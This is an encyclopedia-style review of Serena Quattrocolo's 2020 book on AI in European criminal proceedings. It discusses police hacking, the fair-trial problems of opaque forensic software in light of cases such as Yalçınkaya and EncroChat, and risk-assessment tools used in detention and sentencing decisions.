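# Serena Quattrocolo's "Artificial Intelligence, Computational Modelling and Criminal Proceedings" (2020)

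## The book, its method and the law it relies on

*Artificial Intelligence, Computational Modelling and Criminal Proceedings*, subtitled "A Framework for A European Legal Discussion", is a legal monograph by Serena Quattrocolo, an Italian scholar of criminal procedure. She assesses the use of artificial intelligence in criminal investigations and trials against European standards of a fair trial. Springer published the 230-page book in August 2020 as volume 4 of its series Legal Studies in International, European and Comparative Criminal Law.

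In 2020 Quattrocolo was full professor of Italian and European criminal procedure at the University of Eastern Piedmont, in Alessandria, and dean of its law school. Her university CV lists articles on AI and criminal justice from 2018 onwards, and several share their subjects with chapters of the book. The broadest is *An introduction to AI and criminal justice in Europe* (2019), which appeared in a Brazilian journal of criminal procedure. In it she sets out questions and leaves the answers for a more comprehensive study. She does not say that the book is that study, but the book came out within a year and deals with the same questions.

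Quattrocolo divides the book into eight chapters in three parts. Part one introduces the problem. Chapter 1, "Approaching the Unknown", states the aim, and chapter 2 gives definitions and a theoretical framework. Part two covers evidence gathering. Chapter 3 is about hacking by the police. People used to keep their private lives at home and in their letters, which the law closely protected. They now keep much of it on devices that an outsider can break into, and the police have taken advantage of this faster than legislators have responded. Chapter 4 is about how the defence's chance to challenge evidence changes when software has produced it.

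Part three is about judges. Chapter 5 covers what "predictability" means in criminal justice, chapter 6 forecasts of violence and reoffending, and chapter 7 forecasts of court decisions and their effect on how judges decide. In the closing chapter, *The Gist of the Inquiry*, Quattrocolo summarises her results but declines to call them conclusions, because she wants to start a legal discussion.

Quattrocolo excludes policing and crime prevention from the book because recent literature has largely covered them. In the 2019 article, she also gives a reason of principle. A criminal proceeding can exist only after someone has allegedly committed a crime, so software used to decide where police patrol is not part of criminal procedure. She briefly mentions one such program, X-Law, which Italian newspapers had received enthusiastically, but notes that its forecasts seem to be confirmed because more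 officers in an area make more arrests there.

Policing and prosecution are not always so separate. The same newspapers reported an on-the-spot arrest thanks to X-Law, and many prosecutions begin with an arrest. Italian law also allows measures that restrict a person's movements or freeze assets to prevent crimes, without charging anyone with a particular crime. Quattrocolo knows this, and the first two dozen notes to chapter 3 are largely about policing and prevention. They help her separate information the police collect as intelligence from information a prosecutor will put before a court.

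### The Convention and EU law

The European Convention on Human Rights (the Convention) is a treaty that binds the 46 member states of the Council of Europe, an organisation separate from the European Union. The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg applies it. A person who has exhausted domestic remedies can bring a case there against the state. The judges decide whether the state respected the Convention, but they do not retry the defendant. They read the Convention as a "living instrument" whose meaning develops with society, so a treaty from 1950 can govern police use of malware.

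The book's argument relies mostly on two articles of the European Convention on Human Rights. Article 6 guarantees a fair trial before an independent and impartial tribunal. It includes the presumption of innocence, which the Council of Europe's *Relevant human rights and principles* divides into three requirements: judges must start without a fixed idea of guilt, the prosecution must carry the burden of proof, and the accused must have the benefit of any doubt. It also includes equality of arms, which means each side must have a reasonable opportunity to present its case without being at a disadvantage to the other. B.G. v. North Macedonia, a judgment of 3 November 2026, is an example of an everyday Article 6 case, and the European Court of Human Rights' *Article 6 Criminal* page lists it among the newest. The national courts had convicted a man on testimony that the victim gave before the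 trial, when neither he nor his lawyer was present.

Article 8 protects private and family life, home and correspondence. A public authority may interfere only if the law provides for it, the aim is one that the article lists (such as preventing crime), and the interference is necessary in a democratic society. A police hack that meets these conditions can be lawful.

Neither article contains much about evidence as such. The Convention has no code of evidence, and the Strasbourg court leaves the rules on admitting and weighing it mainly to national law. In the 2019 article, Quattrocolo writes that the two provisions supply benchmarks for how the authorities collect evidence and how courts evaluate it. These benchmarks come from many individual judgments. The European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2025), prepared by the court's registry,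 takes 137 pages to summarise the criminal side of Article 6.

EU law adds a second set of guarantees in the Union's member states. Since the Lisbon Treaty came into force in 2009, the Union has been able to set minimum rules on defendants' rights, victims' rights and the mutual admissibility of evidence between states. It does this through directives, which specify a result that each state must achieve through its own legislation. The European Commission's *Designing criminal law* counts six directives on the rights of suspects and accused persons, covering interpretation and translation, information about rights and charges, access to a lawyer, the presumption of innocence, safeguards for children, and legal aid. The EU's Court of Justice in Luxembourg interprets them, and the Commission can bring a case there against a state that fails to implement them.

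National constitutions also apply, and some are stricter. In some countries, defendants cannot waive all their rights and accept an unfair trial, even willingly, because the public also has an interest in courts that act fairly. So even if a defendant consents to the use of a software tool, the court may still not be allowed to use it.

### Rights as the test

In the 2019 article, Quattrocolo explains why she thinks criminal lawyers need their own test. Criminal law changes slowly because it records values a society already holds, while digital technology changes fast. So tools that engineers had built for other purposes came into use in criminal justice with little exchange between computer scientists and criminal lawyers, and often without a legal framework. The engineers judged these tools by their accuracy and speed.

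Quattrocolo proposes asking instead whether the tool is compatible with the presumption of innocence, equality of arms and, within the limits that a criminal investigation allows, respect for private life. The answers should establish the conditions under which a court or police force may lawfully use it. She insists that the inquiry be neutral and that scholars not start from the belief that such tools violate fundamental rights. She also wants the inquiry to come early, because a state that has built its procedures around a flawed tool will find it very hard to undo the damage.

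She observes that efficiency does not appear in Article 6. The word does not, but Article 6 does promise a hearing "within a reasonable time", so delay can itself be a violation. She also hopes, at the end of her own article, that AI may help Europe's backlogged courts. Her point still holds in a narrower form, because speed is owed to the defendant and cannot make up for breaches of the other guarantees.

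She also asks what it would mean for a machine to judge "better" than a person. It might judge more consistently, but a verdict is addressed to a community that has to understand and accept it, and she holds that this acceptance, more than consistency, is the ultimate task of justice. One may disagree, since two people who receive different sentences for the same act can complain that the inconsistency is unfair. Quattrocolo leaves some room for this objection, because she separates the discretion a judge needs from arbitrariness. An algorithm works against arbitrariness and need not remove discretion, provided that legislators regulate how judge and algorithm interact.

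Her sources follow from the test. A large share of the 140 notes in Chapter 3 cite Strasbourg judgments, including Niemietz v. Germany (1992), on whether an office can count as a "home", and S. and Marper v. the United Kingdom (2008), on how long the police may keep unconvicted people's biometric data. Others cite Luxembourg judgments, including Digital Rights Ireland (2014), in which the Court of Justice struck down the EU's rules on storing communications data. The latest is the second Schrems ruling, on transfers of personal data to the United States, which the court delivered on 16 July 2020, six weeks before the book came out.

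Another source is a study of police hacking that the European Parliament's civil liberties committee commissioned and received in March 2017. Quattrocolo also discusses it in the article. The study found that international debate had focused on the intelligence services and taken the need for surveillance for granted. It recommended that each state first establish that it needs police hacking. Quattrocolo also draws on the philosopher Luciano Floridi's *The Fourth Revolution*, which describes how information technology changes people's understanding of themselves and their surroundings. She uses his work to argue that the old legal concepts of home and correspondence need to be reinterpreted. Her sources are judgments, statutes, official reports and theory, which suit a question about what the law permits but provide little evidence of how well any particular program performs.

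### Theory, translation, automation

The most useful part of the 2019 article tries to separate several worries about AI in court that lawyers often conflate. Quattrocolo begins with a definition by the media scholar Tarleton Gillespie, for whom an algorithm is an encoded procedure that turns input data into a desired output. It need not be software, since a person with a pencil can carry one out. On that basis she finds three layers in any algorithmic decision: a scientific theory that links certain factors to a certain result, the translation of that theory into an algorithm, and the running of the algorithm by a computer.

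She borrows a standard for the theory from the United States. In Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals (1993), the Supreme Court told federal judges how to decide whether scientific evidence is sound enough to admit. They should consider whether the theory can be tested and has been, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often the method errs, and whether the field accepts it. The decision does not bind European courts, but many treat it as a model. For the translation, she asks for what she calls "reverse control", which means that somebody must be able to go back over the coding and challenge the results. Automation adds scale, because cheap computing power and huge stores of data let a machine apply a rule to any number of people in seconds, while a clerk would apply it to a handful.

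An invented scoring rule shows how the layers differ. The rule gives a prisoner one point for a first conviction before 18, one point for two or more convictions for violence in the past ten years, and one point for having no job. A score of two or more means "high risk".

The theory behind such a rule would come from a follow-up study. According to In-Mind's *Minority report*, researchers built the real checklists by gathering information on large numbers of convicted people and noting which characteristics went with reoffending. Suppose they followed 1,000 released prisoners for a year. Of the 200 who scored two or more, 90 (45%) committed a new violent offence, compared with 80 (10%) of the 800 who scored lower. A court that applied the Daubert criteria would want to know whether anyone had repeated the finding with other prisoners, and would notice that 110 of the 200 "high risk" people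 committed no new violent offence.

Mistakes can also arise in translating the theory into code. Suppose a man of 41 is out of work. He was first convicted at 21 and has two convictions for violence, one from four years ago and one from fifteen. Under the rule as the researchers meant it, he scores one point, for being unemployed. But the programmer forgot the ten-year limit, so both convictions count, and he scores two points and is rated "high risk". The mistake is entirely in the code, and anyone who can see the rule and the man's record will find it quickly.

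Automation applies the same theory, with the same mistake, to every prisoner in the country, and it may also hide the mistake. If the program takes its data from official records and prints only "high risk", and the company that sells it keeps the rule secret, the man's lawyer has nothing to check. Quattrocolo calls this opacity, meaning that nobody can verify the procedure afterwards, so nobody can explain the result, let alone justify it.

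Quattrocolo distinguishes between explaining a result and justifying it, following the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt. Explaining a result means showing how the process led from the inputs to the output, and a clear translation is enough for that. The man's lawyer can say exactly where each of the two points came from, and can see from this that the time limit is missing. Justifying a result means showing that the inputs were good grounds for the output, which also takes a valid theory. If the rule gave a point for being born in March, the explanation would be just as complete and easy to follow, but no court could defend the score, because the month of a person's birth has nothing to do with violence. A right to see the source code would not help a defendant much here, because he also needs to be able to challenge the science.

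Quattrocolo therefore argues that lawyers who worry about the judge's discretion should question the algorithm before the machine, because a rigid rule on paper can limit that discretion as much as a program can. She still treats fully automated operation as a danger to the rights of the defence, but as one among several.

Quattrocolo's scheme is weak because it sets two different standards. She asks for a theory that establishes correlations between factors and a result, but for justification she asks for "a causality relationship". Risk assessment tools usually show only correlation. Unemployed prisoners in the invented study reoffended more often, but perhaps because of something else, such as addiction, that also made them lose their jobs. Hardly any such tool could justify its scores if causation is required, but accepting correlation would let many of them pass and make the test much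 less demanding.

The other difficulty is machine learning. The three layers fit a rule that experts write down and programmers then encode. A learning system finds patterns in the data, and there may be no prior theory to translate. Following Hildebrandt again, Quattrocolo notes early in the article that the discretion in such systems lies in the choice of training data. But she does not work this into the three layers, and it is hard to say where in them a badly chosen data set would belong.

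### Why Europe separately

Quattrocolo treats Europe as a separate field from the United States, where courts and prosecutors adopted these tools earlier and on a larger scale. She attributes part of the gap to money and research, since American investment in computing was greater and private firms led it. The rest of her explanation is legal, and some parts of it are stronger than others.

Quattrocolo starts from the fact that most American defendants plead guilty, so there is no trial and the judge's discretion is limited to the choice of sentence. The work becomes more bureaucratic, which creates a need for efficient ways to handle data, including risk assessment. In Europe, she says, most cases still go to trial, with witnesses and oral argument. She gives no figures for this, and there are reasons to doubt that it is true of the whole continent. Guilty pleas are common in England too,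 and she concedes in a note that a "huge range" of English cases end in sanctions that no court imposes. German judges decide many minor cases by written order without a hearing. Prosecutors elsewhere offer alternatives to prosecution. Writing about a French case on the blog Strasbourg Observers in June 2026, Marilena Katsogiannou says that the compatibility of such alternatives with fair-trial guarantees has long been contested in Europe.

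Her next reason concerns the purpose of punishment. American penal thinking moved from rehabilitation to "just deserts", the view that a sentence should match what the offender did. Prison numbers rose, and prison systems looked for models to manage them. European systems remain committed to rehabilitation and to treating each offender individually. Quattrocolo qualifies this contrast by calling the European approach "theoretically" individualised and adding in a note that the turn to just deserts also affected England. The logic is also open to question, because punishing strictly according to desert depends on the past crime and requires no forecast. Rehabilitating a prisoner does require asking what might lead that person to reoffend, and a risk score is one way to assess this.

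Dutch prisons, for example, recently introduced a short instrument, the Risk Screener Violence, to identify prisoners who may need early intervention. In *The Prospective Prediction of Community Violence after Release from Prison*, Smeekens, De Vries Robbé and colleagues (2025) studied 1,320 screenings and found that the ratings were sound predictors of violent offences at six and twelve months after release. Prison employees do the rating, so the prediction involves no automated decision.

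That study also bears on her description of Europe as almost untouched by predictive tools. She bases her claim that such tools are rare in criminal trials on the ethical charter on AI in justice that a Council of Europe commission issued in December 2018, and she notes one exception, a British tool named HART that was then being tested. The Dutch screener does not contradict her, because it is used in prisons, not courtrooms. But she counts the execution of sentences among the stages where American tools are used, and at that stage Europe looks less far behind. There is little newer evidence about courtrooms. The Council of Europe still calls judges' use of such tools "very rare", but it cites the same 2018 charter.

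Her last reason is the Convention itself, along with EU law and the national constitutions, and it does not depend on how many trials or tools there are. A European court must comply with Articles 6 and 8 whatever an American court may accept, so a European lawyer needs a separate analysis even for an identical program. The United Kingdom shows that this is the decisive reason. It has common-law courts, many guilty pleas and the tool she lists as the exception, so its procedure and penal policy are closer to the American side of her comparison. But it is also a party to the Convention, and a British defendant can take a complaint about a risk score to Strasbourg.

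## Evidence produced by software and the equality of arms

### Hacking and the law of the home

In many European countries, police need a judge's permission to search a house, open letters or tap a phone, and some states limit tapping and bugging to a list of crimes. In chapter 3, Quattrocolo argues that the police can now avoid much of this by hacking a device. *Technical Solutions for Legal Challenges* (Quattrocolo, Anglano and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of smartphone spyware, which lets investigators turn on the microphone or camera at any moment, wherever the owner goes, and listen to anyone within range, including people the owner meets by chance. Rules about when the police may bug a house hardly restrict this kind of surveillance.

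A government might reply that spyware is just another method of phone tapping, so existing legislation covers it. According to the article, relying on existing legislation in this way could satisfy Article 8. But Kruslin v. France (1990), which Quattrocolo cites in the chapter, suggests that this depends heavily on what the legislation specifies. The Strasbourg court accepted that rules developed by judges could count as "law", but still found a violation because the French rules did not define whose phones the police could tap, for which offences or for how long.

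Quattrocolo's remedy, a wider reading of "home" and "correspondence", has precedent. In Niemietz, the Strasbourg court held that a lawyer's office could be a "home", partly because the French text of the Convention uses *domicile*, a broader word. In S. and Marper, it found that the United Kingdom had violated Article 8 by keeping unconvicted people's fingerprints and DNA profiles indefinitely, when many other states had set time limits. It added that a state claiming to pioneer a new technology has a special responsibility to strike the right balance. That would count against a police force that started hacking before there were rules for it.

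Her notes also cite a German Constitutional Court decision of 27 February 2008, on a law that let an intelligence agency in North Rhine-Westphalia secretly search computers over the internet. The judges found the old concepts inadequate, because protection of the home does not help someone whose laptop is in a café, and the secrecy of telecommunications no longer covers a message once it is stored on the recipient's device. They therefore derived a new right, to the confidentiality and integrity of information technology systems, from the general right of personality. This supports Quattrocolo's aim more than her method, since the judges added a new right and left the meaning of "home" unchanged. The difference matters less under the Convention, because Article 8 also protects private life in general.

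### From privacy to a fair trial

Even good rules on hacking would not settle whether the evidence it produces is correct. In an invented case, the police suspect a man of arranging a cocaine delivery and seize his phone under a valid warrant. A commercial forensic tool copies the phone's memory and produces a report. According to one line, his account on the messaging app Telegram sent the words "Bring it tomorrow" at 22:14 on 3 March. The man says he received this message and did not send it, and that his reply refusing is missing. The manufacturer keeps secret how the tool turns stored data into a report.

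The man has no complaint under Article 8, because the search was lawful. His problem is that he cannot show the line is wrong. Quattrocolo therefore moves the dispute from the right to private life to the right to a fair trial. She had already made this move in a handbook chapter with Pagallo, *The Impact of AI on Criminal Law and Its Twofold Procedures* (2018). She states it most openly in the 2020 article she wrote with three computer scientists from her university, on the same subject as the book's chapter 4.

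Quattrocolo and colleagues argue that evidence from opaque software puts the defence at a disadvantage. Each side must have an effective chance to challenge the other's evidence, but a defendant can challenge the output of software only if someone can check its accuracy, and opacity prevents that check. If the evidence rests solely or largely on such a process, the trial may therefore breach Article 6. They want defendants to be able to make this complaint whether or not the police also violated Article 8.

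### Testing the argument

It is settled law that parties must have an effective chance to challenge evidence. In Brandstetter v. Austria (1991), the Strasbourg court required "a real opportunity to comment" on the other side's case and held that an indirect and hypothetical opportunity was not enough. The consequences of a breach are less clear. Since the admission of evidence is mainly a matter for national law, the court asks only whether the proceedings as a whole were fair, and it can accept a trial in which one piece of evidence could not be verified, particularly if other evidence was strong.

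Two cases in the article show the difficulty. In Khan v. the United Kingdom (2000), the police had secretly recorded a conversation without legislation allowing it. The court found a violation of Article 8 but not of Article 6, because Khan had been able to challenge the recording's authenticity. In Svetina v. Slovenia (2018), the police had searched a phone unlawfully, and the court noted that the defendant had not disputed the data's reliability. Quattrocolo asks how he could have disputed it. The question is fair for the man in the invented case, but Svetina is a weak example because, by Quattrocolo's own account, the prosecution did not use the phone evidence against the defendant at trial.

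National law can be stricter. Under article 189 of the Italian code of criminal procedure, before admitting a type of evidence that the code does not regulate, a judge must hear both sides on what it can prove. In *Giustizia penale e Intelligenza Artificiale*, Quattrocolo (2022) applies this rule to new digital tools. She warns that a misplaced belief in the machine's infallibility could bring back "legal proof", the old system in which legislation fixed the value of each type of evidence and the judge could not assess it freely. In *Il diritto delle prove penali alla luce della 'quarta rivoluzione'*, she treats automatically generated evidence as a separate category, which a court should admit only once its capacity to prove something has been established. An Italian judge could therefore question the 22:14 line before it reached the trial, earlier than the Strasbourg court could help.

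The article's next premise, that a challenge requires a check on the software, is too strong as stated. Quattrocolo and colleagues say the defence has no argument at all without some technical information. But the man could ask for the other person's phone, which should contain the same conversation, including his refusal, or call a witness who was with him at 22:14. The premise holds where the software's output is the only record, or nearly so. The article's claim is limited to roughly those cases, because it covers only evidence that rests "solely or massively" on an algorithm.

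Quattrocolo doubts that giving the defence the source code would solve the problem of opacity. Only experts can read code, and software that was not designed for later checks may be hard to verify even with the code open. Disclosure can also ruin an investigative tool, because suspects would learn how to evade it and the police would need a new one for almost every investigation. EU law does not require disclosure either. Directive 2016/680, on personal data in policing and prosecution, gives people access to data about themselves but no right to see the code that processed it.

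One alternative is a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of proving that a secret program has a certain property without revealing the program. The manufacturer might prove, for instance, that the version of the tool it had registered in advance produced the man's report. But the designers have to build this in from the start, and the proof covers only the property they chose. If the registered version confuses sent and received messages, it will have done so in this report too, and the proof would not reveal the error. The article notes that such proofs are no use for assessing data gathered by a chain of programs such as trojans.

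The other alternative is for the judge to appoint an expert to examine the tool. The defence would then depend on someone it may not trust, and in many European countries each side would also bring its own expert. Quattrocolo concedes that this could lead to a long dispute that confuses the judge, but courts have faced that problem since they began to hear scientific evidence.

The last step, from opacity to inequality, also has a gap. The manufacturer keeps the tool's workings from the police as well, so the prosecutor cannot explain the 22:14 line any better than the defence can. If both sides are equally ignorant, it is not obvious that their arms are unequal. Quattrocolo and colleagues argue that the prosecution uses public money to buy the newest technology, which the defence can seldom afford, and that an automated result looks neutral, which discourages anyone from questioning it.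 That is true of many cases, but it concerns money and attitudes more than secrecy. The right to adversarial proceedings, which the article treats as intertwined with equality of arms, may be a better basis for objecting to opacity. It entitles each party to know the other's evidence and comment on it, without requiring a comparison of what the two sides know.

### Checking the evidence without the code

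Anglano, Canonico and Guazzone (2017) offer a technical reply to the problem of opacity in *Forensic Analysis of Telegram Messenger on Android Smartphones*. They noticed that the leading commercial tools could decode Telegram's data but did not explain how, and they worked out the decoding independently, by a method that another expert can repeat.

The analyst first lists the user actions in the app that might interest an investigator, such as sending a message or making a call, and designs experiments to cover them. She installs the app on a virtual phone, a program that behaves like an Android phone, and compares the memory before and after to see which files the app has created. Then she performs the actions one at a time, copying the memory after each and comparing it with the previous copy. Any change may be a trace of that action. Because she knows the text of her test message, she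 can search for it and work out how the app stores it. Anglano and colleagues also used Telegram's source code to interpret the data and compared their results with those from a physical phone.

Virtual phones make the experiment easy to repeat. Another expert can set up an identical phone under the same conditions, or test different models and versions of Android. Anglano and colleagues used this method to identify the account on a phone and reconstruct its contacts, calls and messages.

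In the invented case, a defence expert could send "Bring it tomorrow" from one virtual phone to another and compare the records on both to see how Telegram distinguishes a sent message from a received one. The expert would then look up the original record in the copy of the man's phone. If it has the mark of a received message, the expert has shown that the tool's report is wrong without seeing the tool's code. The defence therefore does not always need the source code to mount an effective challenge, at least when it has the underlying data.

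The missing reply is a harder case. If it is still in the memory and the tool missed it, the expert should find it. If someone deleted it, the method may not help, since Anglano and colleagues report negative findings on recovering deleted data. An update to the app may also change how it stores messages, and someone would then have to pay to repeat the experiments.

Quattrocolo and colleagues concede a larger limit. The researchers had free access to the software they studied, but checking afterwards is still impossible where intellectual property or secrecy blocks such access. This concession seems too broad for the commercial tool, because the expert can work around the lack of access. The limit is more serious for police hacking. An experiment can show how an app stores messages, but it cannot recreate what spyware did on one phone on one night, or what an intelligence service copied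 from a foreign server. The defence needs the raw data and a record of how the authorities collected it to establish that. Most of the litigation since the book came out has been about access to this data and these records.

### What courts have ruled since

The leading judgment is the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Yüksel Yalçınkaya v. Türkiye* (2023). Turkish courts convicted Yalçınkaya, a teacher, of belonging to an armed terrorist organisation, which they blamed for the coup attempt of July 2016. The decisive evidence was that he had used ByLock, an encrypted messaging app that the courts believed only members used. Turkey's intelligence service had obtained the data from ByLock's server in Lithuania in early 2016 and gave the raw data to prosecutors that December. Yalçınkaya could read the authorities' reports on the data, but the courts did not answer his request for the raw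 data.

The government argued that the data were reliable. Before handing them over, the intelligence service had computed a hash value, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. A matching hash is good evidence that nobody altered the file afterwards, but it doesn't show what happened during the months when only the service had the data. The Strasbourg judges noted this period and the lack of independent oversight. They said they could not assess the technical precautions, partly because the Turkish courts had never done so.

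They nevertheless accepted that Yalçınkaya had used the app. Internet traffic records from service providers matched the ByLock data. Such records can mislead, and an earlier incident had shown that people could connect to ByLock's server unintentionally, but here two separate sources agreed. This counts against the idea that software output can be challenged or confirmed only if someone can inspect how it was produced.

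The court still found a breach of Article 6, by 16 votes to 1. The prosecution began with the ByLock data, which also supported the claim that only members used the app. The data might have contained something that helped the defence, yet the Turkish courts gave no reasons for withholding them and did not address the central objections about their integrity and value as evidence. When the defence cannot test such evidence itself, the national courts must examine it more closely. The judgment affects far more people than Yalçınkaya, since about 8,500 similar applications were pending in Strasbourg, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Judgment concerning Türkiye* (2023).

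This substantially supports Quattrocolo's position. Yalçınkaya had also complained under Article 8, and the court found the trial unfair without finding a violation of that article. But the judges rejected any special standard for electronic evidence, stricter or more lenient. They also accepted that a state may have good reasons to withhold raw data and that the defence has no right to the whole of a large data set. On this view, opacity breaches Article 6 only when the courts fail to make up for it. The man with the phone could expect an answer to his objection about the 22:14 line, and a reasoned decision if he asked for the underlying data, but the judgment gives him no right to the manufacturer's code.

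EU law offers a firmer remedy. French police, with help from Dutch experts, had infiltrated EncroChat, a network of encrypted phones, and German prosecutors obtained the messages of users in Germany. In *EncroChat* (2024), the Court of Justice of the European Union allowed a prosecutor to request evidence that another member state already had. It also held that a criminal court must disregard evidence if the defendant is not in a position to comment on it and it is likely to have a preponderant influence on the findings of fact. The European Court of Human Rights would have asked whether the whole trial was fair, whereas this rule requires the court to exclude the evidence itself. The ruling supports Quattrocolo's argument where it is strongest, for evidence that could decide a case.

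Much depends on what a defendant needs to "comment effectively", a phrase quoted in eucrim's *ECJ Ruled in EncroChat Case*. Almost all such evidence will meet this standard if he only has to be able to read the messages and deny having written them. But many prosecutions are at risk if he must be able to test how the police obtained and processed the messages, because France has refused to disclose this on grounds of "defence secrecy", as Computer Weekly's *European Court of Justice ruling on EncroChat* reports. Partouche and Berthélémy (2024), who criticise the judgment, point out that it leaves disputes about the data's integrity to the trial court alone.

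At least one trial court has taken the demanding view. VICE's *The encrypted phone bust that was meant to end drug crime* describes a cocaine case in Valencia in which the only evidence besides the drugs was messages from another encrypted network, Sky ECC. The provincial court acquitted every defendant because the defence could not get the raw data: the original message files, the full chat histories and the technical records that would reveal missing or edited messages. This ruling is the closest of these to Quattrocolo's argument, though it does not bind courts elsewhere. According to an opinion piece in Computer Weekly, a Swiss court also threw out hacked messages, but it did so because the hack had violated Swiss sovereignty, a reason unrelated to whether anyone could check the data.

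The European Court of Human Rights has now taken up the same issue. In November 2025 it put questions to the parties in Silgir v. Germany, an EncroChat case, under both Article 8 and Article 6, and in May 2026 it gave Norway notice of a complaint about Sky ECC. The campaign group Fair Trials intervened in a second Silgir case in March 2026. Fair Trials' *Gert Raal Margus Reudolph v. Estonia Joint Written Intervention* (2026) describes how one state collects the data of all a network's users and courts in other states then rely on a product derived from that data. After early litigation, it became usual to supply a bundle of basic French court orders with the product. These orders can help a defendant argue about whether the interception was lawful, but they are little help in finding out whether a message is missing.

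## Predicting defendants and predicting judges

A criminal court mainly has to establish whether the defendant committed the crime, but some of its decisions also depend on what the defendant may do next. Data can be used to predict that behaviour, and software can now forecast the court's own decisions too. Lawyers call both uses of data "predictive justice". Quattrocolo examines them in part three of the book, "Deciding v. Predicting".

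### What "predictable" means

Long before software existed, criminal lawyers used "predictability" to mean that people can foresee what the law punishes and how severely. In the 2019 article, Quattrocolo traces the idea to liberal theories of criminal law and to Jeremy Bentham, who complained that English judges made law as a man does for his dog, by waiting until it does something wrong and then beating it. Article 7 of the Convention, which forbids punishment without law, makes foreseeability a right that states cannot suspend even in war. Chapter 7 of the book, *Predictability and the Criminal Justice Decision-Making Process* (Quattrocolo, 2020), quotes the Strasbourg court's formula, which requires only that people be able to foresee the consequences of an act "to a degree that is reasonable in the circumstances", with legal advice if necessary.

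The designers of risk assessment tools promise instead to forecast what a defendant will do. Such a tool may correctly predict that a man will steal again, but he can't learn from it what counts as theft. It may even make his time in prison harder for him to foresee, because that time now depends partly on how other people with similar records behaved.

Forecasts of court decisions come closer to foreseeability, but they can also be accurate when the decisions were not foreseeable. Del Río Prada v. Spain (2013), which Quattrocolo cites repeatedly in chapter 7, concerned a woman serving a long sentence under rules that let prisoners earn earlier release by working. Spain's Supreme Court changed how courts calculated the reduction, which postponed her release by almost nine years. The Strasbourg court found a violation of Article 7 because she could not have foreseen the change when she was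 convicted. Once the Spanish courts had settled on the new calculation, a program trained on their rulings could have forecast the next one very accurately, but that would not have helped prisoners convicted before the change. Conversely, a verdict can be hard to forecast even when the law is clear, for example when two witnesses in a theft case disagree about who took the money.

Access to past decisions can still help people foresee what the law punishes. In Soros v. France (2011), the Strasbourg court accepted that an investor could have foreseen his conviction although no French appeal court had yet ruled on the offence, partly because lower courts had decided similar cases. A lawyer with a complete database could warn a client about such rulings before the client acts. But the client needs to know which acts to avoid and why, and he cannot learn that from a program that outputs only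 an 80% chance of conviction.

### Scoring a defendant

Like the invented scoring rule for prisoners, a risk assessment tool applies findings about an earlier group to a new person. It gives a category such as "high risk", a probability of reoffending within a certain time, or both. Quattrocolo (2021), in *Forecasting the future while investigating the past*, describes two American tools for decisions about detention before trial.

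The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which 28 jurisdictions used when she wrote, requires no interview. It uses nine facts about the person's age, current charge and criminal history, and gives separate scores for missing a court date, committing a new crime and committing a new violent crime. The score for missing court depends on four facts: whether another charge was pending at the time of the alleged offence, whether the person has a previous conviction, how often he missed a hearing in the past two years, and whether he missed one before that. The federal courts' tool, the Pretrial Risk Assessment (PTRA), also uses social facts such as education, employment, home ownership, drug problems and citizenship. The PTRA's designer worked from about 200,000 federal cases, and the PSA's designers from 750,000 cases in some 300 jurisdictions.

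Both tools are "actuarial", meaning they apply a fixed formula, mainly to a person's past. The main alternative is professional judgement, in which an expert also considers things that can change, such as an addiction. Quattrocolo warns that the expert may be biased without knowing it, and that a score based on old records treats a person as unable to change.

An invented example shows what a court can learn from a score. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 people will reoffend, and that a tool is right about 70% of those who will and 70% of those who will not. It correctly flags 140 of the 200 and wrongly flags 240 of the other 800. Of the 380 people it flags, 140 (37%) reoffend.

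A defendant flagged by this tool has a 37% chance of reoffending, not the 70% a judge might infer from hearing that the tool is "70% accurate". The flag is still informative, because the risk is 20% for the whole group and about 10% for the 620 people without a flag. Whether 37% is high enough depends on the decision. It might justify an order to report to a police station every week. But a court that detained everyone with a flag would lock up 240 people who would not have reoffended in order to stop 140 who would, and it could not use the tool to distinguish between them. The proportion of correct flags is lower for rarer crimes. If only 50 of the 1,000 people were going to commit a violent offence, the same tool would flag 320 people and be right about 35 of them, or 11%.

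Quattrocolo presents this difficulty as the step from the group to the individual. The data describe what happened in a group, while the court decides about one person, who remains free to act differently from the forecast. The objection is sound, but it also applies to judges. A judge who thinks a man without a job or family will probably flee is also generalising from other people, and usually nobody has counted how often she is right. Counting is hard because, as Quattrocolo notes, when an American defendant stays in jail because he cannot pay his bail, the judge may have considered him dangerous or may have overestimated what he could afford.

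### Detention, sentence and release

Courts need forecasts when they decide on pretrial detention, sentences, and release. At sentencing, how much a forecast matters depends on how far the law uses punishment to protect the public from future crimes. American states have gone furthest here. Notaro (2021), in *Predictive Algorithms and Criminal Justice*, mentions a sentencing algorithm that Pennsylvania adopted, a project its sentencing commission had worked on since 2010.

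Italian law is much more restrictive. Article 220 of the code of criminal procedure bars expert evidence on a defendant's character at trial, although it permits psychiatric evidence. Experts may assess character later, when a sentence is carried out. In the 2019 article, Quattrocolo concludes that an Italian court could not use a psychological assessment of the risk of reoffending to decide guilt or the sentence. The bar less obviously covers a tool like the PSA, which adds up entries in official records without any psychological examination. Before trial, Italian judges already have to consider a suspect's previous convictions when they assess the risk of new offences.

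Forecasts are hardest to justify before trial, because the law presumes the suspect innocent and the judge still knows little about him. Many legal systems have responded with presumptions, rules that tell the judge to assume a risk. In 1991 Italy introduced one for a list of organised crimes. If there was enough evidence of the crime, the judge had to send the suspect to prison and could not consider house arrest, unless the suspect showed that he posed no risk. In 2009 legislators extended the list to crimes unconnected with organised crime, and in 2010 the Constitutional Court began to strike down the automatic choice of prison. When Quattrocolo wrote in 2021, prison was still automatic for mafia membership, terrorism and sedition unless the suspect rebutted the presumption.

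Such a presumption is an algorithm in Quattrocolo's broad sense. It turns a charge into a prison order without a computer and removes the judge's discretion. Legislators can enact it without testing whether the people it covers are dangerous. A validated score has some appeal by comparison. Quattrocolo cites an American study that found the PTRA more nuanced and more effective at identifying high-risk suspects than the federal presumptions, which rely mainly on the charge.

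The comparison partly changed Quattrocolo's mind. She still believes that article 220 rules out risk assessment tools in Italy, both before and during trial, but she has begun to think that better detention decisions depend more on better information than on better legal formulas. Standards from outside the law might guide judges and perhaps reduce detention, provided the standards are accurate and validated and the judge still gives full reasons.

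American evidence only modestly supports the hope that risk assessment will reduce detention. Quattrocolo reports research by Megan Stevenson on Kentucky, which made risk assessment mandatory in bail decisions in 2011. Judges released more people at first, but over the next two years detention rates rose above their level before the reform.

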